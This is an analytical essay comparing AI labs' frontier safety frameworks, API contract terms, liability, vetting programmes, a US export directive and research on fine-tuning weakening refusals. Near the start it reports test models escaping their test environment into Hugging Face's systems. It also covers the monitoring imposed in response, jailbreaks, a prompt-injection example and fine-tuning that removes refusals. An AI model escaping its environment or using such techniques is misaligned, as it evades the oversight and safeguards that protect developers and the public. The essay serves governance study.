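OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers frontier models as defined in California law and general-purpose models with systemic risk as defined in EU law. Both definitions refer to the computing power used in training. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has deployed outside the company, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

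In the summer of 2026, internal use became harder to treat as a side issue. Models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts published models. No API customer, fine-tuner or end user was involved, so the earlier sum of harm over access routes would need a separate row for the developer's own testing. At about the same time, OpenAI found early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework.

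OpenAI responded with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It now required automated monitoring whenever a model at or above a certain level of ability used tools during such training or in tests. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

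The same post promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite. OpenAI kept using the old text in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices at that point. Its precautions had moved ahead of its written policy, which is better than falling behind it, but outsiders were left without a settled text to hold the company to.

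Anthropic's threshold for automated research can apply without any one model reaching it. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI capabilities are improving, or will improve, at double the rate expected without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial reason. This second condition is harder to meet than it sounds because growth compounds. If normal progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled rate multiplies it by 81.

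In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this test. The threshold is not met if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but overall progress stays level or slows because other sources of progress are declining. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate of progress is weak evidence of that. The test therefore does not measure how much of the research AI is doing.

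On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. A business deciding whether to build on Mythos 5.2 might read only the statement about the model, but the one about the company is probably more informative for this risk.

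### Which routes, and whose misuse

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy describes the argument that any frontier developer should be able to make. For known chemical and biological weapons, the developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". The policy does not define "product surfaces", but it contrasts them with the less restricted tools that employees use, so the term presumably means the apps and APIs that outsiders use to reach a model.

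In Anthropic's framework, the list of people to guard against grows with the model's abilities. The lowest threshold covers people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for new weapons covers a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Once AI can automate research, the developer should be able to rule out serious help to teams backed by the most powerful states, and to its own staff. Unlike most corporate policies, Anthropic's includes chief executives among the insiders whom internal controls should restrain.

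These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic itself promises less. It expects to keep meeting the standard for known weapons but does not guarantee this, because attackers adapt. For new weapons, it promises policy proposals for governments and protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to a wider set of uses. It does not say it expects to meet the industry standard for new weapons.

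A misaligned model can be dangerous even without a malicious user. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that, for most of the misalignment it considers, the company's own use of its models is more likely to cause catastrophic harm than customers' use. If that is right, a safety claim that covered only the API would miss the larger part of this risk.

In the bank-letter case, a fine-tuner changed the model before anyone built a product on it. If the fine-tuner did this on the developer's servers, the altered model would probably count as a product surface under Anthropic's policy. But the policy never mentions fine-tuning by customers and requires no separate safety argument for a customer's version. It mentions modified weights only in connection with theft or tampering. The only obvious occasion to raise customer fine-tuning is when the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee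 in charge of the policy, reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes slightly closer to covering copies that other people alter, though it has no rule for them. Under the framework, OpenAI fits its precautions to a model's "release and distribution strategy". For models covered by the EU AI Act, it also updates its risk assessment when further training materially changes what a model can do. That might include a customer's fine-tuning, though the passage seems more likely to mean OpenAI's own training.

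Neither document treats open release separately. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders can get them only by theft. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework likewise strongly emphasizes security against theft, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. That reasoning applies equally to weights that a developer gives away, since a downloader gets the same file a thief would. A policy that requires strong precautions against theft ought to address open release too.

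Meta was publishing its leading models when it wrote its first framework, so the framework had to cover open weights. Meta presented openness partly as a safety measure, on the grounds that outside researchers could examine published models and report their findings. The framework set no separate threshold for open weights. Meta was to judge the remaining risk in the setting where it planned to release a model, and to withhold any model whose risk stayed above the moderate level. A plan to publish weights should therefore change the assessment, because downloaders can switch off any filters. How much it does so in practice depends on how hard Meta's testers try to remove the safeguards themselves.

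OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) urges governments to require developers, the companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. OpenAI's own frameworks contain no such division of responsibility. The proposal is close to Brown's rule that responsibility should follow control, and both are weaker when a model's weights are published. It deals with cybersecurity, where it is fairly easy to establish who controls a system. It would be harder to apply to a fraud in which every system worked as its owner intended.

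### What changes when rivals are less careful

Until 2026, Anthropic's central promise was to limit the absolute risk from its own models, mostly regardless of what other labs did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". However, it kept the right to relax its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

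Version 3.0, in February 2026, built the exception into the policy's structure. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry list if other labs don't. It argues that this is a collective action problem, because the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful lab stops while careless ones continue, the careless labs set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

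In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) added some practical reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear public signal that prompted governments and other labs to act, but the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with real participants took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the stricter precautions might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had judged that its highest security level, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

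Some of these reasons are stronger than others. It's hard to fault a company for withdrawing a promise it believes it cannot keep, and the security example is a good one. The argument about careless rivals is weaker, because every lab can make it. If three labs each believe the other two will carry on regardless, all three will carry on, and each can cite the others as proof that it was right.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worried that other labs would use Anthropic's rewrite of the RSP as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, it preferred that labs be honest about their constraints rather than make promises they wouldn't keep.

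That conclusion about candour seems right, but it leaves open whether the new policy constrains Anthropic enough. The policy still counts absolute risk. For every threat, each report must give the risk that remains after precautions, and Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small given rivals' models. If the company finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on its small marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and precautions with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits, and report what it did to warn the public and to push for regulation. But Anthropic can now continue after reporting a high absolute risk and justifying its decision, whereas under the old promise such a risk was a reason to stop.

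Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs.

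Most plausible futures lie between the two cases in which Anthropic promises to wait. If three labs are within a few months of each other and one of them is careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that is a statement of intent. The question became practical in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications".

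In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

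The condition about overall risk counts only the risk that OpenAI's change would add to a baseline that already includes the careless rival's model. The more dangerous that model is, the easier the condition is to meet. The requirement to keep safeguards "more protective" is weaker than it seems, since it may only mean being better than the lab that caused the problem. If the rival blocks 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 99% to 50% and still be well ahead. It would then have to show that the change added little to the overall risk, which would be difficult if OpenAI had far more users. Public acknowledgement is the most useful of the four conditions, because outsiders can check whether it happened.

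The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators, has no clause that lets the company relax its safeguards because a rival has been careless. This makes it stricter on this point than OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable under the Frontier Governance Framework.

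Another criticism of the 2025 text is that it committed OpenAI to little, which makes its rule for relaxing requirements matter less. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the text clearer than its predecessor but said it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

Google DeepMind has recommended its security levels to the whole industry, reasoning that one developer's security is worth much less if others leave equivalent models unprotected. In 2025, xAI instead set numerical limits, such as requiring its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted requests. Such a limit stays the same however competitors behave, and anyone with the same test can check it. But it covers very little, because it measures only the behavior of the model xAI tested, not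 how many people send such requests or how much damage the answers do.

If competition keeps labs from being careful on their own, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds them all. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for such a rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants to slow AI development but rejects halting it as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. His proposed legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the labs, and limit the speed of AI-driven research. Such a law would weaken the excuse that a competitor would have done the same anyway, at least for competitors the law covers.

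### Who signs off

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and decide whether to proceed, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent of the shareholders and chooses some of the directors. If a marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This is a sensible safeguard, because people running a company are badly placed to judge whether competition with other companies justifies a risk. But someone has to decide whether the argument played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority the rule is supposed to limit.

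Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. A review that the trust requests may stay private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publicly reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

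Readers cannot repeat that calculation with confidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This commercial secrecy may be justified, but it means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR could examine the private report and was free to disagree.

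At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The 2026 framework also assigns legal responsibility for compliance with California's law to OpenAI OpCo LLC, and for the EU code to OpenAI Ireland Limited. A named company with a board is more useful to a regulator or claimant than a general statement about culture. It is less clear who does the underlying work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

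The table sets the frameworks side by side. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI describe their texts of 2025.

| Framework | Models covered | Routes and misusers | Altered and open copies | Do rivals' models matter? | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 (July 2026) | All public models; internal ones with markedly higher misalignment or research risks | Product surfaces, stolen weights, insiders, the model itself; from science graduates up to states | Stolen or tampered weights only; no rule for customers' fine-tuning or open release | Yes, but Anthropic must still report absolute risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust if a marginal argument plays a major role |
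| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025; changes announced August 2026) | Models with High or Critical capabilities | Severe harm from tracked capabilities, including during development at the Critical level | No separate threshold | Yes, under four conditions | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; a board committee oversees |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Models that meet the Californian or EU legal definition; mainly those deployed externally | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Precautions depend on how OpenAI releases the model; no rule for copies that others alter | No clause | Named OpenAI companies; the Irish company's board for the EU |
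| Meta (2025, with later change of threshold) | Frontier models | Cyber, chemical and biological attacks | Risk judged in the planned release setting, open or closed | Less than before: "substantially contribute" has replaced "uniquely enable" | Senior leaders |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Frontier models that reach critical capability levels | Misuse, stolen weights, misaligned models | Stolen weights, because a thief can remove the safeguards | Security levels are recommendations for the whole industry | Internal governance bodies |
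| xAI (August 2025) | Grok models | Dangerous requests, loss of control | Limits apply to the model as xAI tests it | The numerical limits do not refer to rivals | Designated risk owners |

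## What passes to the businesses and users who reach a model through an API?

The labs' safety frameworks leave ordinary fraud to other documents, which for a business using a model through an API are mainly a contract and a usage policy. These make the business responsible for judging the model's answers and policing its own users, and set out who pays if somebody sues.

### One request, there and back

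Suppose the company in the bank-letter case runs its writing assistant on a developer's API. A subscriber asks the assistant to write a letter telling a customer of a particular bank to move her savings to a new account. The product adds the company's standing instructions to the request and sends both to the API under the company's account. The developer's software, or a cloud host's, checks the request, and the model either refuses or writes the letter. Another filter may check the answer before the product receives it. The subscriber prints and posts the letter.

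| Step | Who sets the rules | Who can filter | Who can keep logs | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subscriber asks for a letter | The company, within the limits of the developer's policy | The company | The company | The company can close his account |
| The product sends the request to the API | The developer, and the cloud host if there is one | The developer or cloud host | The developer or cloud host, as far as the contract allows | The developer or cloud host can suspend the whole company |
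| The model answers | The developer through training; the company through its instructions | The developer or cloud host | As above | As above |
| The product shows the letter | The company | The company | The company | The company, but nobody can recall a posted letter |

The developer can see which company's account a request came from, but it may not know which subscriber made the request unless the product sends a label for each user. The company can identify the subscriber, at least by payment card, but knows little about how the developer's filters work.

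Until November 2022, OpenAI required customers to register their applications, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026). It then switched to a combination of automated and manual monitoring. Businesses could launch products with less paperwork, but OpenAI knew less about what they were building and had to identify risky products from their traffic.

### What customers have to do themselves

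Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them first. It must also warn its users to check factual statements before relying on them.

OpenAI similarly holds a customer responsible for everything people do through its application. If a user breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and can suspend it itself if the customer is slow. A developer can therefore sometimes remove one fraudster without shutting down the product. If it can't single out the fraudster, it has to rely on the customer or suspend everyone.

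The companies differ most over children and professional advice. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) rule out a homework helper for 15-year-olds, because customers may not use the API in products that under-18s are likely to use. OpenAI's agreement allows minors with a parent's or guardian's consent. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows products for minors if the customer follows extra guidelines.

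The rules also vary for a product that tells people which medicine to take. Google bars customers from using the API to give medical advice. OpenAI requires "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" in tailored advice that needs a licence. Anthropic requires a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation to review it before anyone receives or acts on it. It also requires that the person affected be told that AI helped produce the recommendation.

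Anthropic's review rule covers eleven areas, including credit, housing and employment. Anthropic said in an earlier update that its high-risk requirements applied only to outputs shown to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A tool that ranks job applicants for an employer might have fallen outside those requirements because the applicant never sees the ranking. The current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, plainly covers such a tool. The policy exempts some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim.

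These duties would do little to protect the pensioners. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban fraud and impersonation, so the subscriber has broken the rules, but writing a business letter isn't one of the uses that require human review. Anthropic also requires that chatbot users be told they are dealing with AI, but the user here is the subscriber, who already knows, and nobody has to tell the pensioner who opens the letter.

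Companies pass on more responsibility for agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Google makes the customer "solely responsible" for what its agentic services do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions of its personal agents (dots), including purchases. This seems fair when an agent does what its user asked, but it is harder to defend when the agent does something that neither the user nor the customer could have predicted, because the developer is then most likely to understand why it happened.

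### Who covers whose legal bills

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers, and to pay any judgment, if a third party claims that their authorised use of the service infringes that party's intellectual property, such as a copyright. Customers promise to defend Anthropic against claims over their inputs and over any use, by them or their users, that breaks the usage policy, such as fraud.

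Suppose 200 pensioners lose $5,000 each to letters written with the assistant, and they sue the developer and win $1 million. On Anthropic's terms, the developer could ask the company to pay all of it, because the contract's limit on liability doesn't apply to indemnities. If the company blamed the developer's filters for its own losses, it could recover nothing for lost profits and no more in total than the fees it had paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spends $60,000 a year on the API could recover at most $60,000.

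The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. This exception could be important if the pensioners won because the developer had been careless, but lawyers could dispute whether carelessness is a violation of law.

OpenAI asks more of its customers in the May 2025 version of its agreement. They must cover claims related to their applications whether or not anyone broke a rule, and the indemnity clause has no exception for OpenAI's own faults. OpenAI, too, caps its other liabilities at 12 months' fees, but the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

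Customers get only narrow protection in return. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other technology, which most products do. OpenAI covers copyright claims over the model's output, but not if the customer switched off or ignored a relevant filter or safety feature. That gives customers a financial reason to leave such features on. Google's additional terms for the Gemini API contain no indemnity, though a legal commentary published by Mondaq lists Google among the companies that protect customers against intellectual property claims over outputs. The commentary adds that these offers have exceptions and generally don't cover free versions.

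Promises about quality are narrower still. Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or that the service is fit for a particular purpose. OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation, but otherwise makes similar disclaimers. Google warns customers who connect its models to robots that the models may act unpredictably and that customers use them entirely at their own risk.

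These terms are easier to justify for a general-purpose model than for most products, because a developer that charges a few cents to generate a letter can't sensibly insure every use of that letter. But under the same terms, a small company may take on unlimited liability for its users' frauds, while the developer promises almost nothing about how well its service detects fraud.

### Why the contract doesn't bind the pensioner

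Because a contract creates obligations between the people who agree to it, Anthropic's terms bind the parties and their successors. The pensioner is neither a party nor a successor, so the liability cap, disclaimers and arbitration agreement don't stop her from suing the developer in court.

She normally cannot enforce the contract either, because the company promised Anthropic, not her, that its users would follow the usage policy. Some legal systems let a contract give rights to outsiders, but these terms give none to victims of fraud. She must instead rely on a duty that the law imposes, such as a duty to take reasonable care. A developer may then cite its ban on fraud in its defence, and liability law determines how far that "misuse" argument succeeds.

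The indemnity therefore affects only who bears the cost after she wins. It also protects the developer only if the firm that gave it can pay. If the company selling the assistant has $100,000 and no insurance, the developer in the example would have to pay the other $900,000. Developers therefore have a reason to care who their customers are, even when the contract puts the whole loss on the customer.

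### Where the developer's view narrows

Contracts let a developer suspend customers who break its rules, but the developer has to find out about the breach first. Cloud hosting, zero data retention and resold access each make breaches harder to detect.

When customers used Anthropic's models before Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, their prompts and answers stayed with AWS. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, customers had to accept a setting that sent this data to Anthropic in order to use it, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days and could have staff review it.

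Securosis complained that AWS had stopped being a neutral broker. Customers who had chosen a cloud host to keep their data away from the developer had a fair grievance. Anthropic also had a good reason for wanting records that would help it study jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and shut down successful ones. It explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspected no developer could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

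The later arrangement, in which AWS keeps the traffic and checks it with software without passing it on, gives customers back much of their privacy, but it leaves Anthropic dependent on AWS to notice a new kind of attack. For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. This is a sensible compromise for privacy, but the records won't include any fraud that the classifier missed. Eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing. The storage rule doesn't cover gpt-oss-120b and its smaller version, whose weights OpenAI has published.

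When a customer chooses zero data retention, AWS writes no requests or answers to durable storage and shares none with the developer. Bedrock blocks requests to any model that requires retention. Filters can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't review past requests. This matters most when a fraudster keeps trying until a request gets through. Without a log, a reviewer would find it much harder to see that one person had tried the same thing 100 times, and the developer could truthfully say that it blocks 99% of requests even though the fraudster succeeded.

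Resale also hides users from the developer, who sees a single busy customer even if the account holder has sold access to a thousand people. Banning that account cuts off honest buyers too, while a fraudster who was using it can move to another reseller. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. OpenAI bans the buying and selling of API keys, the credentials that identify a customer's account.

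Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) has also required businesses to get OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. A company that only builds the models into its own product doesn't need approval, so the writing assistant would be exempt. The distinction is reasonable, since a product with a narrow purpose limits what people can ask for. But a product that adds very little to the model is hard to tell apart from direct access.

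### What vetting restores

Identity checks recover some of this lost information. Anthropic can require business customers to cooperate when it asks to verify who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic then learns about the company, but not necessarily about the company's subscribers.

Programmes for vetted users go further, because some legitimate work looks like misuse. A security engineer testing her employer's network, for example, may send the same request as an attacker. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which can loosen particular safeguards for approved applicants. OpenAI can grant exceptions to chosen partners after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the precautions. Each exception covers only that partner and use. Google may review applications that turn down its safety settings.

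Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying architecture, but Mythos 5 runs without some of the usual safety restrictions, according to ForkLog. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a collaboration with the US government. Mythos 5 is an update to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic opened in April to a limited group of cybersecurity experts and suppliers of critical software. The company planned to let selected biology researchers use Mythos 5 later.

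Vetting reduces the number of harmful attempts rather than raising the share that safeguards block. Suppose a vetted group makes only 10 harmful attempts and the loosened safeguards stop half of them. Five succeed, compared with 100 on the public API in the earlier example, where filters stop 99% of 10,000 attempts. The vetted route leads to much less harm despite its much lower block rate, at least if each success is equally damaging. That may not be true with a model as capable as Mythos 5. Vetting also doesn't prevent misuse by someone who steals an approved firm's password, or by an employee who turns dishonest after the check.

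### Dividing duties by role

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software trade association BSA, argues for passing duties along the chain so that each company's responsibilities fit its role. BSA distinguishes developers from "integrators", which build models into applications, and from deployers, which use those applications. Its account of what each company knows is close to that of Reed and colleagues, and it adds that deployers can oversee a model's use, review its outputs and hear complaints. BSA argues that giving each company the duties it can carry out should protect consumers better and spare companies obligations over things they can't control.

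BSA points to privacy law as a precedent. Many privacy laws separate a "controller", which decides how and why to use personal data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The comparison is limited because a model's developer, unlike a processor, makes most of the decisions that determine how the model behaves before any customer uses it.

The main objection is that a law or contract could give integrators and deployers the duty to make a product safe without the means to examine the model, its most important part. BSA itself acknowledges that both usually lack direct insight into a model's initial development. Contracts can make this worse by restricting how customers examine the model. Anthropic forbids customers to reverse engineer its service, or to jailbreak its models without permission. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI does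 allow customers to evaluate and benchmark its models, so the company in the example could measure how often the assistant writes bad letters. But it might need permission to try to break the safeguards its product depends on, as a determined fraudster would.

BSA could reply that its principle also limits what anyone may demand of an integrator, since a company that can't inspect the model shouldn't be responsible for its hidden faults. That reply is convincing only if somebody else is responsible for them. Dividing duties by role works when the developer must share its test results, including the failures, and customers may test the finished product thoroughly. Without those conditions, the division mostly shifts blame to firms with less information.

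The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, offers a more detailed scheme. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its board approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into five layers: the business use, the information, the application, the platform and the model. Under the framework, every component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI wants to end the familiar situation in which the model's supplier blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations.

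Its worked example is a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after an attacker slips instructions into the text it reads. Each party answers for its own layer:

- The developer answers for how susceptible the base model is to such attacks, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud company answers for isolating its customers from each other, which limits the damage.
- The application's builder answers for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
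- The organisation using the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and having a plan for incidents.

This is more useful than a general appeal to shared responsibility because each party can see in advance what it is supposed to do. It helps less with the bank letters, because CoSAI makes users accountable for following acceptable-use policies and here the user is the criminal. The framework suits organisations whose staff want the system to work properly. It also barely covers faults that arise only between layers, such as when a model imitates banks well and the product doesn't check identities. Even in CoSAI's list, one party has "primary" responsibility for safety controls on an agent's tools and another has "supporting" responsibility, so it may be hard to keep to a single accountable party for each activity.

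In CoSAI's framework, being "accountable" for a problem mostly means having to fix it. The framework makes a developer accountable for its model's susceptibility to attack, but the developer's standard contract may limit what it owes a customer for a resulting loss to a year's fees.

BSA and CoSAI both assume the dispute is among companies, but customers and governments don't have to accept the companies' division of labour. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares to a passenger. The airline had to pay the passenger $812.02, whichever layer had failed.

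### When the state asks who the users are

The US government went much further on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department now required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

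Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone. A developer can ask where a customer is based, but location is weak evidence of citizenship, and many of the people affected were using other companies' products. To exclude only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed reliable identity records from each of those companies as well as from its own users.

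Under the contracts, customers were responsible for monitoring their users. The directive instead held the developer responsible for who made every request. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. If such orders became common, a company selling a writing assistant might have to check its users' passports before it could offer them the best models.

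Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It said it had seen only a narrow technique, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. This was a marginal-risk argument with other companies' current models as the baseline, and it is stronger than in many cases because Anthropic compared the specific outputs that had caused the alarm. However, the company was judging its own product, and it noted that the government had given no details of the concern in its letter. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised the concerns. If so, Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, helped prompt the order that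 shut them down.

Access returned first to users the government could identify. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

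The order's legal basis remains disputed. Khawam notes that it is doubtful whether giving someone access to a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives only the model's answers. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that this order had not followed a transparent statutory process.

Customers who lost the models had little recourse. Anthropic's terms let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits it from providing, and exclude any liability for the consequences. Constellation Research suggested that businesses plan for sudden withdrawals by avoiding the newest models or using open ones that they can keep. A business that runs an open model on its own computers can't lose it to an order requiring a developer to switch off an API, but it has to supply the filters, logs and user checks that the developer or cloud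 host would otherwise have provided.

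## Does a safety claim survive fine-tuning?

A developer tests a model before release, and then other firms change it. A developer that calls its model safe may mean that the released version is safe, that ordinary fine-tunes of it are safe too, or that even the most dangerous version anyone could make from it is safe. These claims need different evidence, and a model can meet one but not another.

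### What fine-tuning changes

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting text from an enormous collection of documents. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to behave like an assistant, which includes refusing harmful requests. This training mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again to make the model's answers more like the fine-tuner's examples. If every example shows a request followed by a helpful answer, the model practices answering but not refusing.

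Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that very little training could undo a model's refusals. According to their policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both models they tested, at a cost of $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The models then helped with kinds of harm that the examples hadn't covered, which suggests that the training had removed a general restraint rather than taught a new skill. They also found that harmless examples could weaken refusals, but did not establish why.

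Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of those versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, the paper's threshold for weakened refusal. One model complied with 24% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 92% afterwards.

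The kind of data made a large difference. Refusal weakened in 54 of 63 small fine-tunes of the seven main models when the data was general examples of following instructions. It weakened in only 3 of 42, all versions of the same model, when the data was maths problems or medical exam questions. Chance also mattered. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random seed, and compliance differed by up to 26 points between runs. In 4 of 40 combinations, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others didn't. A fine-tuner whose model passes a safety test therefore can't assume that the next version will pass, even if it is trained on the same data.

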